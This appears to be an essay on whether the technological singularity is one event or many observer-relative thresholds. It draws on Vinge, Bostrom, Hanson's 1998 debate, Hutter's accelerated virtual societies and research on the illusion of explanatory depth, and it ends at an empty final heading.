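# Is the singularity one event or many thresholds?

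## What "the singularity" means

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point or period when technological change becomes too fast or too strange for unaided humans to follow. Writers usually tie it to artificial intelligence (AI) and often predict a date for it. The usual argument is that once machines out-think people, machines will drive progress and people will no longer be able to predict where it leads.

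In one imagined year, an AI researcher works beside systems that propose and run most of her experiments. Results arrive faster than she can read them, and she has stopped guessing what her field will look like by winter. That same year, a hospital in her country uses AI to read scans. Its managers find the changes demanding, but they can still plan roughly what equipment to buy, which staff to retrain and which rules to rewrite over the next two years. In a farming village on another continent, people plant and sell much as they did five years earlier.

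Whether the singularity has happened in that year depends on what the word means, and the word's history supports more than one answer. If it refers to the building of a certain machine, or to a certain rate of progress in the world as a whole, the answer is the same in all three places, even if the villagers hear the news last. If it refers to people losing the ability to follow events, the singularity seems to have reached only the researcher. One could also argue that it reached the villagers first, since they could never follow AI research and so, in a sense, lost track of it long before she did.

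### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest commonly cited use of the term comes from a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his late colleague about the accelerating progress of technology. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) quotes the passage, in which progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam's sentence describes change that speeds up until a way of life ends, and mentions neither thinking machines nor the limits of prediction.

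The statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for the singularity in 1965, though the passage that later writers quote does not contain the word. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems at a rising pace. His definition applies whether or not anyone understands what is happening.

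In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge combined Good's mechanism with von Neumann's word. He expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence by one of four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He defined the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", but he also wrote that for him its essence was superhuman intelligence, and that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking only of normal progress. His definition therefore has a cause (the arrival of superior minds) and an effect (the failure of human foresight), and he generally wrote as though the two would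 happen together.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularized the term in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted in the book that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045. His argument rests on what he named the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each stage of technology provides better tools for making the next, and that success attracts more resources, so the rate of exponential growth itself increases. Kurzweil treats the singularity as a period on this growth curve and gives it a calendar date.

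By 2009 Sandberg had listed nine meanings of the term. Some differ greatly from Kurzweil's. In one, the singularity is the inflexion point at which growth stops accelerating and starts to slow. Sandberg observed that many writers, including Vinge, combine several meanings, and that they often conflate developments that are likely to occur in parallel but need not.

### Three claims, and whose date each has

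The most useful distinction comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), who commented on Vinge's idea in a debate organised by the economist Robin Hanson (1998). Bostrom's comment, *Singularity and Predictability*, points out that "singularity" could refer to at least three distinct things. The first, verticality, is a time at which technological development becomes extremely fast. The second, superintelligence, is the creation of superhuman AI. The third, unpredictability, is a time beyond which "we can predict nothing", except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

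Bostrom then asked what we should say if progress goes vertical and superintelligence arrives, but people can still predict a good deal. We could say that there was no singularity, or that there was one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom considered this a purely verbal question. But it affects whether the singularity has one date or many, because the claims about progress, superintelligence and unpredictability have different kinds of date.

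To put a date on verticality, someone must first choose what to measure, such as world output or the number of inventions, and how fast counts as extremely fast. Both choices are open to dispute. Once they are made, the date follows from the data, and two people with the same figures will arrive at the same year whether or not they understand the inventions. An analyst could also measure each country separately and find that progress had gone vertical in one but not in another. That would yield several dates, but each would be a fact about a place, like the year of a country's first railway.

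Superintelligence would arrive on the same date for the researcher, the hospital and the village, just as the first powered flight took place in 1903 even for people who had never heard of aeroplanes. The date might be hard to find or define, but it would still be the same for all three. A developer might keep the first superintelligent system secret, or experts might disagree about whether it qualifies. By some of Vinge's routes, such as the gradual tightening of links between people and machines, there might be no single day when it arrived.

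Unpredictability, by contrast, depends on who is predicting, what they know and how far ahead they are looking. Bostrom's "we" treats humanity as one forecaster. Read strictly, his wording does give a single date, the moment when even the best-placed human, with the best tools, can foresee nothing beyond the laws of physics. But this is a very strong claim, because it implies that people could not obtain knowledge of the later world, rather than that they happen to lack it. Bostrom doubted that it would come true even if the other two did. He thought, for example, that people might predict a good deal from the values that the builders of a superintelligence gave it.

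A weaker reading is more plausible and closer to what people fear. On this reading, unpredictability begins when someone can no longer anticipate change well enough to act sensibly. The date then depends on whose foresight is meant, what they need to foresee and how far ahead. A singularity in this sense could be observer-relative, with a date that varies by person or institution. Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commentators, therefore preferred the term "concept horizon".

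Vinge is the author most responsible for the picture of a single event, but his own paper also describes foresight failing in one occupation before others. He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to feel the concrete impact of the coming change, because their job was to extrapolate technology in detail and more and more of them met "an opaque wall across the future". He expected people in other creative fields to run into the same difficulty later. He considered this a symptom of the approaching singularity, though, and used the name only for the arrival of superhuman minds.

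People disagree about how closely the claims are connected. In the mailing-list debate, Hanson appears to quote Vinge calling vertical progress only a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. If that is right, a superintelligence could exist for some time without progress going vertical. Progress could also become too fast for many people to follow well before any machine surpassed the most capable humans.

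### Singularities and horizons in physics

"Singularity" and "horizon" are terms from mathematics and physics that refer to different things. Much of the intuition that the event must be the same for everyone comes from these terms.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. The simplest example is 1/*x*, which grows without limit as *x* shrinks towards zero and has no value at zero. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, has a singularity at the centre of an idealised black hole, where its equations give an infinite curvature of space and time. Most physicists take this as a sign that the theory no longer applies there. In a later version of his survey (2013), Sandberg argues similarly that if a growth model's curve runs to infinity on a certain date, some factor the model omits will probably take over before then.

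*Machines of Loving Grace (2025)* traces the name to a function that breaks down, usually because its value heads towards infinity. Vinge defined the term more carefully in his slides for a conference talk, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, as a place where some regularity is lost, though not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite. He took from physics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is less knowable.

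An older usage does not require growth. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* recounts that the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "singular points" at which an imperceptible difference decides between two outcomes. His examples included a rock loosened by frost and balanced on a mountainside. No one can predict the outcome at such a point because no one can measure finely enough.

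A horizon, by contrast, is a boundary on what someone can observe. The event horizon of a black hole encloses the region from which no light will ever escape. For a black hole that does not rotate, its radius is 2*GM*/*c*², where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the mass of the hole and *c* the speed of light. For the mass of the Sun, the radius is about three kilometres. The horizon is a feature of spacetime, and astronomers in different galaxies would agree on where it lies. A traveller who fell through it might notice nothing at the moment of crossing, but would still have crossed the same surface.

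A cosmological horizon, by contrast, depends on where the observer is. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, light that leaves a sufficiently distant galaxy today will never reach the Earth. The boundary is a sphere centred on the Earth. Astronomers in another galaxy have their own, equally real sphere, and they could receive light that will never arrive here. The horizon at sea also depends on the observer. A person sees about five kilometres across the water from a height of two metres and about 36 from a hundred metres, so a sailor on deck and a lookout on a cliff have different horizons at the same moment, and the sailor's moves with the ship.

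Calling the singularity an event horizon therefore suggests a single boundary that everyone crosses in the same place, while someone who calls it a prediction horizon may mean something more like the sailor's. Physics has both kinds, and the choice of image doesn't show which one fits technology. The comparison is also loose, because physical horizons stop signals from arriving, whereas the researcher in the example receives more signals than she can make sense of.

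### Three contrasts that are easy to confuse

Disputes over the singularity are often about whether it would be sudden or gradual, whether there would be one or many, and whether its date would be the same for all observers or depend on the observer. Each question can be answered independently of the others.

Suddenness concerns how long the transition takes. In his 2005 slides, Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, which might be over in less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning, from a soft takeoff, which takes years and whose beginning and end people might still be debating. Number concerns how many transitions there are. Sandberg noted that a singularity might be local, with one entity or small group racing ahead, or global, with the whole economy changing. Several local singularities would mean several dates. Observer-relativity concerns whether the date depends on an event in the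 world or on the limits of somebody's understanding.

There could be several singularities without any of them being relative to an observer. Hanson has argued that the human economy has already shifted abruptly to faster growth, with the arrival of farming and again with industry. When each shift happened does not depend on who understood it. A threshold that is relative to an observer can also be sudden. For example, a law firm might ignore AI for years and then, within a month, become unable to make sense of the changes around it.

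A singularity can be both gradual and common to all, which is the combination people most often overlook. Sam Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, described one in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he began by announcing that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took this to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman's own claim was more cautious. He wrote that researchers were using AI to speed up AI research, which he called a "larval version" of self-improvement and distinguished from a system that rewrites its own code unaided. On either reading, the horizon is a stage in the development of the technology and does not depend on what any individual can grasp.

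In the rest of the essay, Altman describes a gradual change. "The singularity happens bit by bit," he wrote, and wonders become routine. He expected the 2030s to be wildly different from any earlier time in some respects, though he thought living through the change would feel "impressive but manageable". He kept the ideas of superintelligence and very fast progress but largely gave up the idea that people will be disoriented. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything will be fine, when by default it clearly will not be.

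Altman wrote that this is how things look "from a relativistic perspective", meaning relative to a person's place in time. Exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, he wrote, although "it's one smooth curve". This is true of any steadily exponential process. If a quantity doubles every year, it will grow about a thousandfold over the next ten years, whichever year one starts from. The view changes with the date, but it doesn't differ between people alive in 2025. Altman wrote throughout of a single "we" who climb together.

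Much of Altman's argument depends on whom he means by "we." He wrote, for instance, that after some initial shock "most of us are pretty used to" living with AI. By his own account, hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day, so most of the world's roughly eight billion people were outside the group whose experience he was describing.

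## The argument that each observer has a separate threshold

For the 1998 discussion in which Chislenko proposed the term "concept horizon", Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered each one. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could then join a debate on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. Hanson later selected fifteen of the posts, in which Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued over what a singularity would be and who would notice it.

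### "Horizon" or "singularity"

Chislenko began with the point that whoever makes a prediction chooses which quantities to forecast and how far ahead to look. He thought people usually chose badly. They had plotted population, then energy use, then expansion into space, then computing power, and each time had treated all of history as preparation for whichever curve was steepest. He recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

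Chislenko thought the development of civilisation depended on an interplay of ideas and technical systems that nobody could model well and most people had never tried to understand. For most people, then, the point of unpredictability had already arrived. The future would confuse them about as much as the present did, and only the pace of change would vary. He preferred the term "concept horizon" because it implies an observer, allows many points of entry and has a position that keeps moving. But he thought large research organisations might build increasingly accurate models of the whole system and understand it better than any of their predecessors had.

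Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, thought the singularity might be largely a matter of perspective. Progress bewilders anyone who imagines watching it while standing still, as an industrial society might bewilder an isolated band of hunter-gatherers. But Sullivan saw no reason why people at the cutting edge, who constantly revise their picture of the world, couldn't follow events. In a later post, one of those by Finney and colleagues, he imagined human beings dissolving into a shared pool of thinking abilities. A science-fiction writer might be unable to imagine stories beyond that point, while an economist saw only a modest rise in national output.

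In the thread *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Lorrey (1998) described the singularity as the horizon of each person's vision of the future. He argued that technology that brings the horizon closer also makes people more intelligent and able to see further, so the horizon recedes and they never reach it. He also thought that the internet culture of 1998 was already incomprehensible to some people, so its members had passed beyond those people's horizon. He expected the gaps to widen until each nation contained several civilisations that could not understand one another, and anyone too many software generations behind became obsolete at work and in culture. The writer Damien Broderick joked that this must be why outsiders used such worshipful terms as "geek" and "nerd". The joke has some force, since people who cannot follow what others are doing may not feel overwhelmed by it.

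Vinge replied on 19 September, in a message that Hanson (1998) posted for him under the title *Singularity: Vinge on "horizon" v "singularity"*. He conceded that "a person who becomes greater than human" would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon. He still preferred "singularity", partly because he expected a change that would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. "Horizon" reminded him of past technological horizons, which the human mind was naturally flexible enough to accommodate. He acknowledged that augmented participants might adapt easily even to the larger change.

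Vinge also objected that "horizon" suggests a traveller who remains the same person throughout, and he doubted this would be true if change were large or fast enough. A four-cell embryo becomes a child, and one could call the child an enhanced embryo, but he thought the change was too great for the image of a horizon to fit. He then imagined the distributed computer systems of the time, with their unstable, shifting processes, scaled up until some of the processes had human or greater powers. He found it hard to describe the result as "us" moving along to better things. He did grant that "horizon" has one advantage: it implies that change is ongoing.

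Vinge's concession covers only people who become more than human. It leaves the AI researcher, the hospital managers and the villagers of the earlier example all still facing the same threshold. His point about identity also raises a problem for Chislenko, who had advised people to give up the idea of a fixed self and think of themselves as processes. That may make radical change less frightening, but it also makes a personal threshold harder to date, because someone can lose track of events on a certain day only if the same person exists before and after it.

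### The argument in four steps

Together, the remarks of Chislenko, Sullivan and Lorrey suggest an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The singularity is the point at which change exceeds what an observer can comprehend.
2. Observers differ in how much change they can comprehend.
3. No observer's limit is privileged over the others.
4. Therefore the singularity has many threshold dates, which vary with the observer.

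Let *C*(*t*) be the pace of change at time *t*, and let *L*(*t*) be the fastest pace a particular person can follow at that time. The person's threshold date is the first moment when *C*(*t*) exceeds *L*(*t*). That date has already passed for Chislenko's "most people". Lorrey's amplified thinkers have no such date, because their *L* rises as fast as *C*. The argument therefore does not guarantee that every person has a threshold date.

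### Does every failure of prediction count?

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist on Hanson's list of invitees, later objected to defining the singularity as a point past which we cannot predict. He wrote that by this definition the stock market is a permanently rolling singularity, and so is most of the weather.

A reader of Szabo's post replied that people can predict a good deal about both the stock market and the climate. Share prices tend to rise over the long run, and investors know that extreme swings are fairly common. Debates about global warming concern a range of a few degrees, and nobody considers a rise of a million. Similarly, a farmer may not know whether it will rain on a particular day next month, but she knows what weather is possible at that time of year and can plant, drain and insure her fields accordingly. Her model of the weather works even though it leaves her uncertain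 about that day. The first premise excludes cases like hers only if it means that the model itself fails, so that people no longer know which possibilities to prepare for.

Szabo gave other examples that are harder to exclude. He asked how many people in the 1440s had envisioned a society in which most people could read, and how many in the early 1950s had envisioned life after the sexual revolution. People did lack the right model in these cases. Szabo saw both as complex changes that evolved over time and denied that they were singularities in any meaningful sense. Under the first premise, though, they might have been singularities for somebody.

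Some writers accept this. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued that the singularity has already happened, that it is usually called the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. He pointed to unpredictable exponential growth, disorienting changes in human life, and vast inhuman systems for processing information, namely markets and bureaucracies. Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 conference thought one gentle version, in which people and machines merge into a larger organism, had taken place centuries earlier. A definition that admits so many cases is consistent, but it no longer picks out anything unprecedented, which is what worries most people who use the word.

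The definition would be narrower if it separated foreseeing a change from keeping up with it. Hardly anyone in the 1440s could have foreseen mass literacy, but it spread over centuries, so each generation had to cope with only part of the change. A comprehension limit could then be defined as the fastest pace of change that someone can follow well enough to anticipate and act on, over the period for which they have to plan. By that definition, most people in history stayed within their limits. Industrial society would have pushed Sullivan's hunter-gatherers past theirs, because it could overturn their lives within a few years.

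This leaves the question of how much understanding is enough. In his post on whether posthumans are understandable, the programmer Hal Finney discussed the common comparison of humans facing superior minds to insects facing humans. Insects grasp almost nothing about human life, he wrote, but a butterfly avoids large animals, including people, and fleas and cockroaches have thrived around humans without any insight into them. Their models of humans work reasonably well for the few things they need to predict. People might likewise be able to predict some aspects of posthuman behaviour without coming close to understanding posthuman thought.

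If Finney is right, a threshold depends on the task as well as on the observer. Charpentier (1998), who agreed with Lorrey in the same thread, suggested that there might be "a continuity" of horizons in every domain of knowledge or ability. The hospital managers might lose track of drug discovery years before they lose track of scanning. A threshold also depends on which change the observer is trying to follow. The villagers never followed AI research, but they may be well short of any threshold for the changes that affect their lives and plans. Restricting the first premise to changes of that kind avoids the odd result that someone can pass through a singularity without any effect on what they do.

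den Otter (1998), answering Lorrey in the thread, objected to defining the singularity by comprehension at all. If it is, or begins with, the emergence of superintelligence, he wrote, then it is a real event at a fixed time, perhaps 30 years away. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity: Horizon*, proposed separate names for a "Horizon", which people may or may not have reached depending on whether they compare themselves with the past or the future, and a "Transcendence", in which superintelligences remake the world. He considered it a matter of semantics which of them was the real singularity. The first premise is therefore a choice of definition, and den Otter's definition gives a single date even if the other premises are true.

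Vinge's position moved some way towards the observer-relative definition. In his written replies to the thirteen commentators, he noted that they most often criticised his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. His intuition still favoured that claim, but he also offered a milder one, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, found little to object to in the milder wording. "Less understandable" is a matter of degree, unlike "unknowable", so the same progress can be less understandable to some people than to others.

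### Are human differences too small to matter?

Few people would deny that comprehension limits differ, but the objection to the second premise is that the differences may be trivial. A bright goldfish and a dull one are equally ignorant of human affairs, and if superintelligence is as far above people as people are above goldfish, the gap between a professor and a villager hardly matters. Den Otter similarly argued that people share the traits of one species however much they differ in knowledge, whereas a superintelligence would be like "a completely alien life form".

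Hanson doubted the comparison with goldfish because he thought a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against this. Sullivan went further, tentatively proposing that all undamaged human beings, and any other thinking beings, can comprehend the same things given enough time and data. If he is right, people's limits differ only in how quickly they can take things in and how much they can hold in mind at once. Those differences are enough for the second premise, because a person who needs twenty years to understand a change cannot keep up if the next one arrives in two.

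The objection also concerns the world after superintelligence arrives, while the threshold dates in the argument may fall before then. The gaps between these dates depend on how the change accelerates. Suppose the pace of change doubles every two years, and three people can follow a pace of up to 2, 8 and 32 times today's. They will lose track after 2, 6 and 10 years respectively. In general, if one person's limit is *r* times another's and the pace doubles every *D* years, their threshold dates are *D* × log₂ *r* years apart.

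A runaway process gives a very different result. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes a schedule by Yudkowsky in which AI systems do the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the pace of change rises in step with computing speed, the same three people lose track after 2, 3.5 and 3.875 years. Someone who could follow a pace a million times today's would keep up until about two minutes before the end of the fourth year. The dates still differ, but they are nearly the same for all except the least able.

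Yudkowsky told the list that he had meant the schedule as an illustration of feedback, not as a technical argument. In response to the schedule, Hanson said that computers had not improved faster in proportion to the number of people working on them. Physical limits would also stop any such process before it became infinite. The calculation nevertheless shows that the objection depends on whether the transition is a runaway. If it is, human differences are trivial, but if the pace of change doubles at a steady rate, they can separate people's thresholds by many years.

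In the slower case, people who had crossed their thresholds would live alongside people who had not. Finney expected new ideas to leave the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them, and predicted a "social shear" in which some people push ahead, others hang back and others try to hold society together. Hanson answered that economic growth had long been like this, because there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice. Vinge imagined something like a "third world" spread across the planet, perhaps even city block by city block.

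### Whose limit sets the date?

Even if the thresholds are years apart, one of them might deserve to be called the singularity more than the rest. In his 1993 paper, Vinge described the change "from the human point of view", as though humanity had only one point of view. That shared viewpoint could be that of the best-informed people or that of humanity as a whole.

The argument for dating the singularity by the best-informed observers is that they are the last to lose track. While the builders of AI systems can still predict roughly what comes next, they can warn and advise everyone else, and governments can act on what they say. Once the builders can no longer make such predictions, no human can. Similarly, families give up a language in different years, but linguists date its death to the loss of its last fluent speaker, and people don't generally consider that date arbitrary.

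The comparison supports both sides, however. The last speaker's death is the right date for a history of the language, but a grandchild can't learn from it when her own family lost the ability to talk to its elders. Similarly, whether anyone can still steer the technology depends mostly on the limit of the best-informed observers. But a school board deciding what to teach needs to know whether it can plan, and a laboratory's understanding is little help unless someone passes it on in a usable form.

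It is also hard to say who the best-informed are. They are likely to be the people who use AI most to extend their own understanding, and by Lorrey's reasoning their horizon recedes as they advance. The standard gives a single date only after someone decides how much help an expert is allowed. If experts can use the best available tools, the date moves later each time the tools improve and may never come. Without those tools, the date may pass while people in laboratories still understand events quite well.

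Treating humanity as a single observer raises a similar problem. Hanson argued that groups understand things that no single member does, so humanity's limit may be far above any individual's. But "humanity understands it" could mean that some person does, that some organisation does, or that the people who need the knowledge can get it. These could stop being true in different decades.

The third premise is therefore too strong. The best-informed human's limit does have a special claim if the question is when human foresight ends altogether. But the argument still works with a weaker premise, that no single limit is right for every purpose. The conclusion is then that there are many threshold dates, and that the last has special importance for humanity as a whole. This is compatible with the strict reading of Bostrom's unpredictability, which concerns only the last date, but it adds that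 other people may have lost the ability to plan long before then.

### Hutter's insiders and outsiders

Hutter, a computer scientist, described a process that looks entirely different to two kinds of observer. He imagined a society of intelligent programs, perhaps copies of human minds, living in a virtual world inside computers that grow steadily more powerful. He called these programs insiders. Outsiders are biological humans who watch the process at their ordinary speed.

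Suppose that all the extra computing power speeds up the virtual world evenly, so that the inhabitants and their surroundings accelerate together. The inhabitants cannot detect this from within their world, because their clocks and everything else around them speed up as much as their thoughts do. If they can see the outside world, it appears to slow down, and the people in it seem slower but no less clever. If the acceleration runs away, so that an endless future for the inhabitants fits into a finite time outside, the outside world appears to them to come to a halt.

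To outsiders, a virtual society accelerated a thousandfold lives through a year in less than nine hours. A historian outside who can read its records only as fast as the events originally unfolded will be 999 days behind after the first day. Hutter expected outsiders to follow events for a while by recording them and studying the recordings in slow motion, though they would fall further and further behind. Later their equipment would be too slow to record the details, and they could measure only coarse statistical properties, as a physicist measures the temperature of a gas. He supported this with a result from information theory, that perfectly compressed data cannot be told apart from random noise. A society that stored and sent its information with maximum efficiency might therefore look like noise from outside.

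Hutter doubted that the outsiders would still connect what they saw with intelligence by this stage. They would notice an explosion of speed, and perhaps rising intelligence up to a point, but they would not witness intelligence growing without limit. The insiders would notice no explosion. Hutter asked whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group experiences one. Someone who dates the singularity by the machines' measurable abilities can answer yes, but someone who dates it by human comprehension has to say that it happened to the outsiders when they lost track and never happened to the insiders.

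Hutter observed that this is the reverse of a fall into a black hole. The falling astronaut reaches the singularity in a finite time by his own clock, while a distant observer sees him slow down and never quite vanish. *The event horizon is near*, a short blog post, compares Kurzweil's singularity to an event horizon that always appears further down to the person falling in. This resembles Lorrey's receding horizon, but there is little support for his idea in the physics, because the astronaut's fall does end.

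The model shows that a threshold can depend on the observer, but it gives little support to the idea that humans would have many different thresholds. The outsiders all think at roughly the same biological speed, so in a fast enough acceleration they would lose track at almost the same time, as in the runaway schedule above. The important division is between those who accelerate and unassisted humans as a group.

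Hutter considered people who might try to stay between the two groups by connecting their brains to computers. He argued that the biological brain has a fixed capacity, so only the artificial part of such a person could keep growing, and it would eventually make the biological part superfluous. He described this as a gradual way of "getting sucked into the inside world". Vinge rejected the term "horizon" because of the same difficulty, that a person who avoids a threshold by accelerating may not be the same person afterwards.

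The outsiders' position also depends on how far human intelligence falls short of the maximum. Hutter used a measure that scores agents from zero to one by how well they achieve goals across a wide range of environments, and in theory there is a maximum score that no agent can exceed. If humans are near that maximum, the insiders could outdo them mainly in speed and access to information, and outsiders with good enough recordings could play them back slowly and understand what was happening. Hutter doubted that humans are so close to the maximum, but he could not rule it out.

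Hutter called his scenarios caricatures and expected an actual virtual world to contain a mixture of faster and slower minds. The assumption that everything speeds up equally is the least realistic one for present-day humans. AI speeds up only some of what surrounds a person, so most people are neither insiders nor pure outsiders. Hutter analysed one such case, in which the environment accelerates and the person does not. That person receives more information for each decision and may decide better, just as someone held up by slow colleagues gets more done when those colleagues speed up. The benefit lasts only as long as the person can process the information. The AI researcher in the earlier example was better informed at first because of her systems, and she began to lose track only when they produced results faster than she could read them.

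## How much one person can understand

In the four-step argument, each person has a single limit, *L*(*t*), the fastest pace of change they can follow. But following a technology can mean at least four things: being able to use it, explain how it works, predict what it will do, or control it. A person can have some of these abilities without the others, and so may have several threshold dates even for one technology.

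### Using, explaining, predicting and controlling

Using a system means getting the result one wants from it, while explaining it means saying which parts or causes produce that result. In English, the same words can refer to either. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" That person wants instructions, and an explanation of short-range radio waves would not help.

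Predicting a system means saying in advance what it will do, including in conditions one has not tried, while controlling it means being able to change, stop or correct it. A phone's owner can predict that the battery will last until evening, but may have little control over an update the manufacturer sends overnight.

Doctors can use a drug for decades without knowing how it works. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed, in 1971, that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and fever. Until then, doctors could roughly predict aspirin's effect and control it through the dose, but they couldn't explain it. Seismologists, by contrast, can explain earthquakes well but can't predict when the next one will come or prevent it.

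The comprehension limit concerns what someone can anticipate and act on, so it depends mainly on prediction and control. Someone who can no longer explain a technology has not necessarily passed that limit, and most people could never explain most of the devices they own. In one of the posts by Finney and colleagues, Sullivan remarked in 1998 that he already heard people say no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. Pilots could still fly the 747, and accountants could still use Excel.

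Being able to explain a technology matters more when conditions change. A doctor who knows how a drug works can work out which new drugs are likely to be dangerous in combination with it, which is hard to do from its observed effects alone. People who lose the ability to explain a technology may therefore find later that they can't predict it either.

The dates can be far apart. Suppose again that the pace of change doubles every two years, and that someone can learn to use new technologies 16 times as fast as she can learn to explain them. She will lose the ability to explain them eight years before she loses the ability to use them. People can also lose control first. A hospital manager may know exactly how often an AI system misreads scans and still be unable to switch it off, because the radiologists who used to do the work have left.

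### Whether people would notice

People tend to overestimate how well they can explain things. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and used it to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

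Participants rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them. They overestimated their grasp of mechanisms by more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have since reported the illusion in children and in both novice and expert adults. *Understanding, fast and shallow* adds that people's memory performance under mental load predicts how strong their illusion is.

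Part of the drop in ratings may come from how the question is worded. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people asked how something works may instead answer an easier question, whether they can operate it, and that they rate themselves lower when the wording points to the mechanism. If so, they are less overconfident than the ratings imply. Even so, a person's claim to understand a technology is weak evidence that she could explain it.

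These results suggest that people would notice some thresholds much sooner than others. Someone who can no longer use a system finds out as soon as she tries. But she could lose the ability to explain it and not notice for years, because nothing in her daily life makes her write out the causal steps. The experiments asked about things that stay the same, such as zippers, so they do not measure how well people judge their grasp of something that keeps changing.

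The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion of understanding will grow as information becomes easier to obtain, though it doesn't measure this. One possible cause is that people mistake what they could quickly get from a search engine or an AI system for their own knowledge. The AI researcher in the earlier example might read a summary of every result her systems produce and feel well informed, though she could not reconstruct any of the experiments.

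Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replied that scientific explanations are always incomplete, because a complete one would require knowing every variable in the system. He recommended that scientists build formal models and preregister their studies by publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Anyone could do a simpler version of this for a technology by writing down what she expects of it over the next year and then comparing her predictions with what happens. If her predictions get steadily worse, she is probably approaching the limit of what she can understand, even if she thinks she understands the technology well.

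### Goldfish and universal minds

These are limits on what people know at a given moment, and study can often overcome them. Vinge's comparison of humans with goldfish implies a limit that study could not remove. Hanson quoted him as calling goldfish "permanently clueless" about the human world. Vinge did not think that speed would close such a gap, since a dog that thought very fast still couldn't play chess. He told Finney and colleagues that human minds copied into computers and run faster would have only "weak superhumanity", because the minds themselves would not become much greater.

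Sullivan's answer drew on the theory of computation. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program another computer can, given enough time and memory. Sullivan thought that at least many people could act as such machines. A superior mind would then differ from a human one in degree, as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with four kilobytes. He saw no reason to believe that there are minds above ours that differ in kind, as a computer differs from a wristwatch.

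Hanson doubted the goldfish comparison for a related reason. He argued that goldfish cannot think abstractly at all, whereas a system with a general language can understand almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail. The physicist David Deutsch later made a broader claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he called human beings "universal explainers" who can understand anything that any other being can, with machines supplying the extra speed and memory.

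Finney's argument about insects is much narrower, since it concerns only prediction. It could hold even if Vinge is right that humans could never explain what a superintelligence does.

Sullivan's argument is weakest where it moves from computing to understanding. Someone with a pencil and enough paper can carry out every instruction in a program without knowing what the program is for. The philosopher John Searle made a similar objection to machine intelligence in 1980, when he imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook. If universality means only that people could follow each step of a superior mind's reasoning, they might still not understand it. Sullivan conceded that he might never find out if he was wrong.

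The goldfish comparison also has a weakness. It relies on one large step that did happen, from animals without language to humans with it, and a single case is poor evidence that another step of the same size remains. Neither side has a test that could settle the matter before a superintelligence exists. Even if Sullivan and Deutsch are right, some people would still lose the ability to explain the most capable minds sooner than others.

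### Why time and memory still separate people

Suppose understanding all the new work in a field takes 3,000 hours a year, and a researcher has 1,000 hours a year for reading. She can understand any paper she picks, as Sullivan would expect. But her backlog grows by 2,000 hours a year, and after five years it would take her ten years to clear, even if no new work appeared. A colleague who reads three times as fast could keep up with the whole field, even though both of them can understand any paper in it.

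A reader has to hold several parts of an argument in memory at once to see how they fit. Paper helps, and Sullivan called it an important cognitive enhancement. But he suspected that keeping track of the design of one 1990s processor, the Pentium Pro, might exceed a human's attention span even with plenty of paper. Looking up what one has forgotten also takes time, so a poor memory slows reading. A summary saves that time, but it leaves things out, and its readers have to trust whoever or whatever wrote it.

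### Half a million lines of code in eleven days

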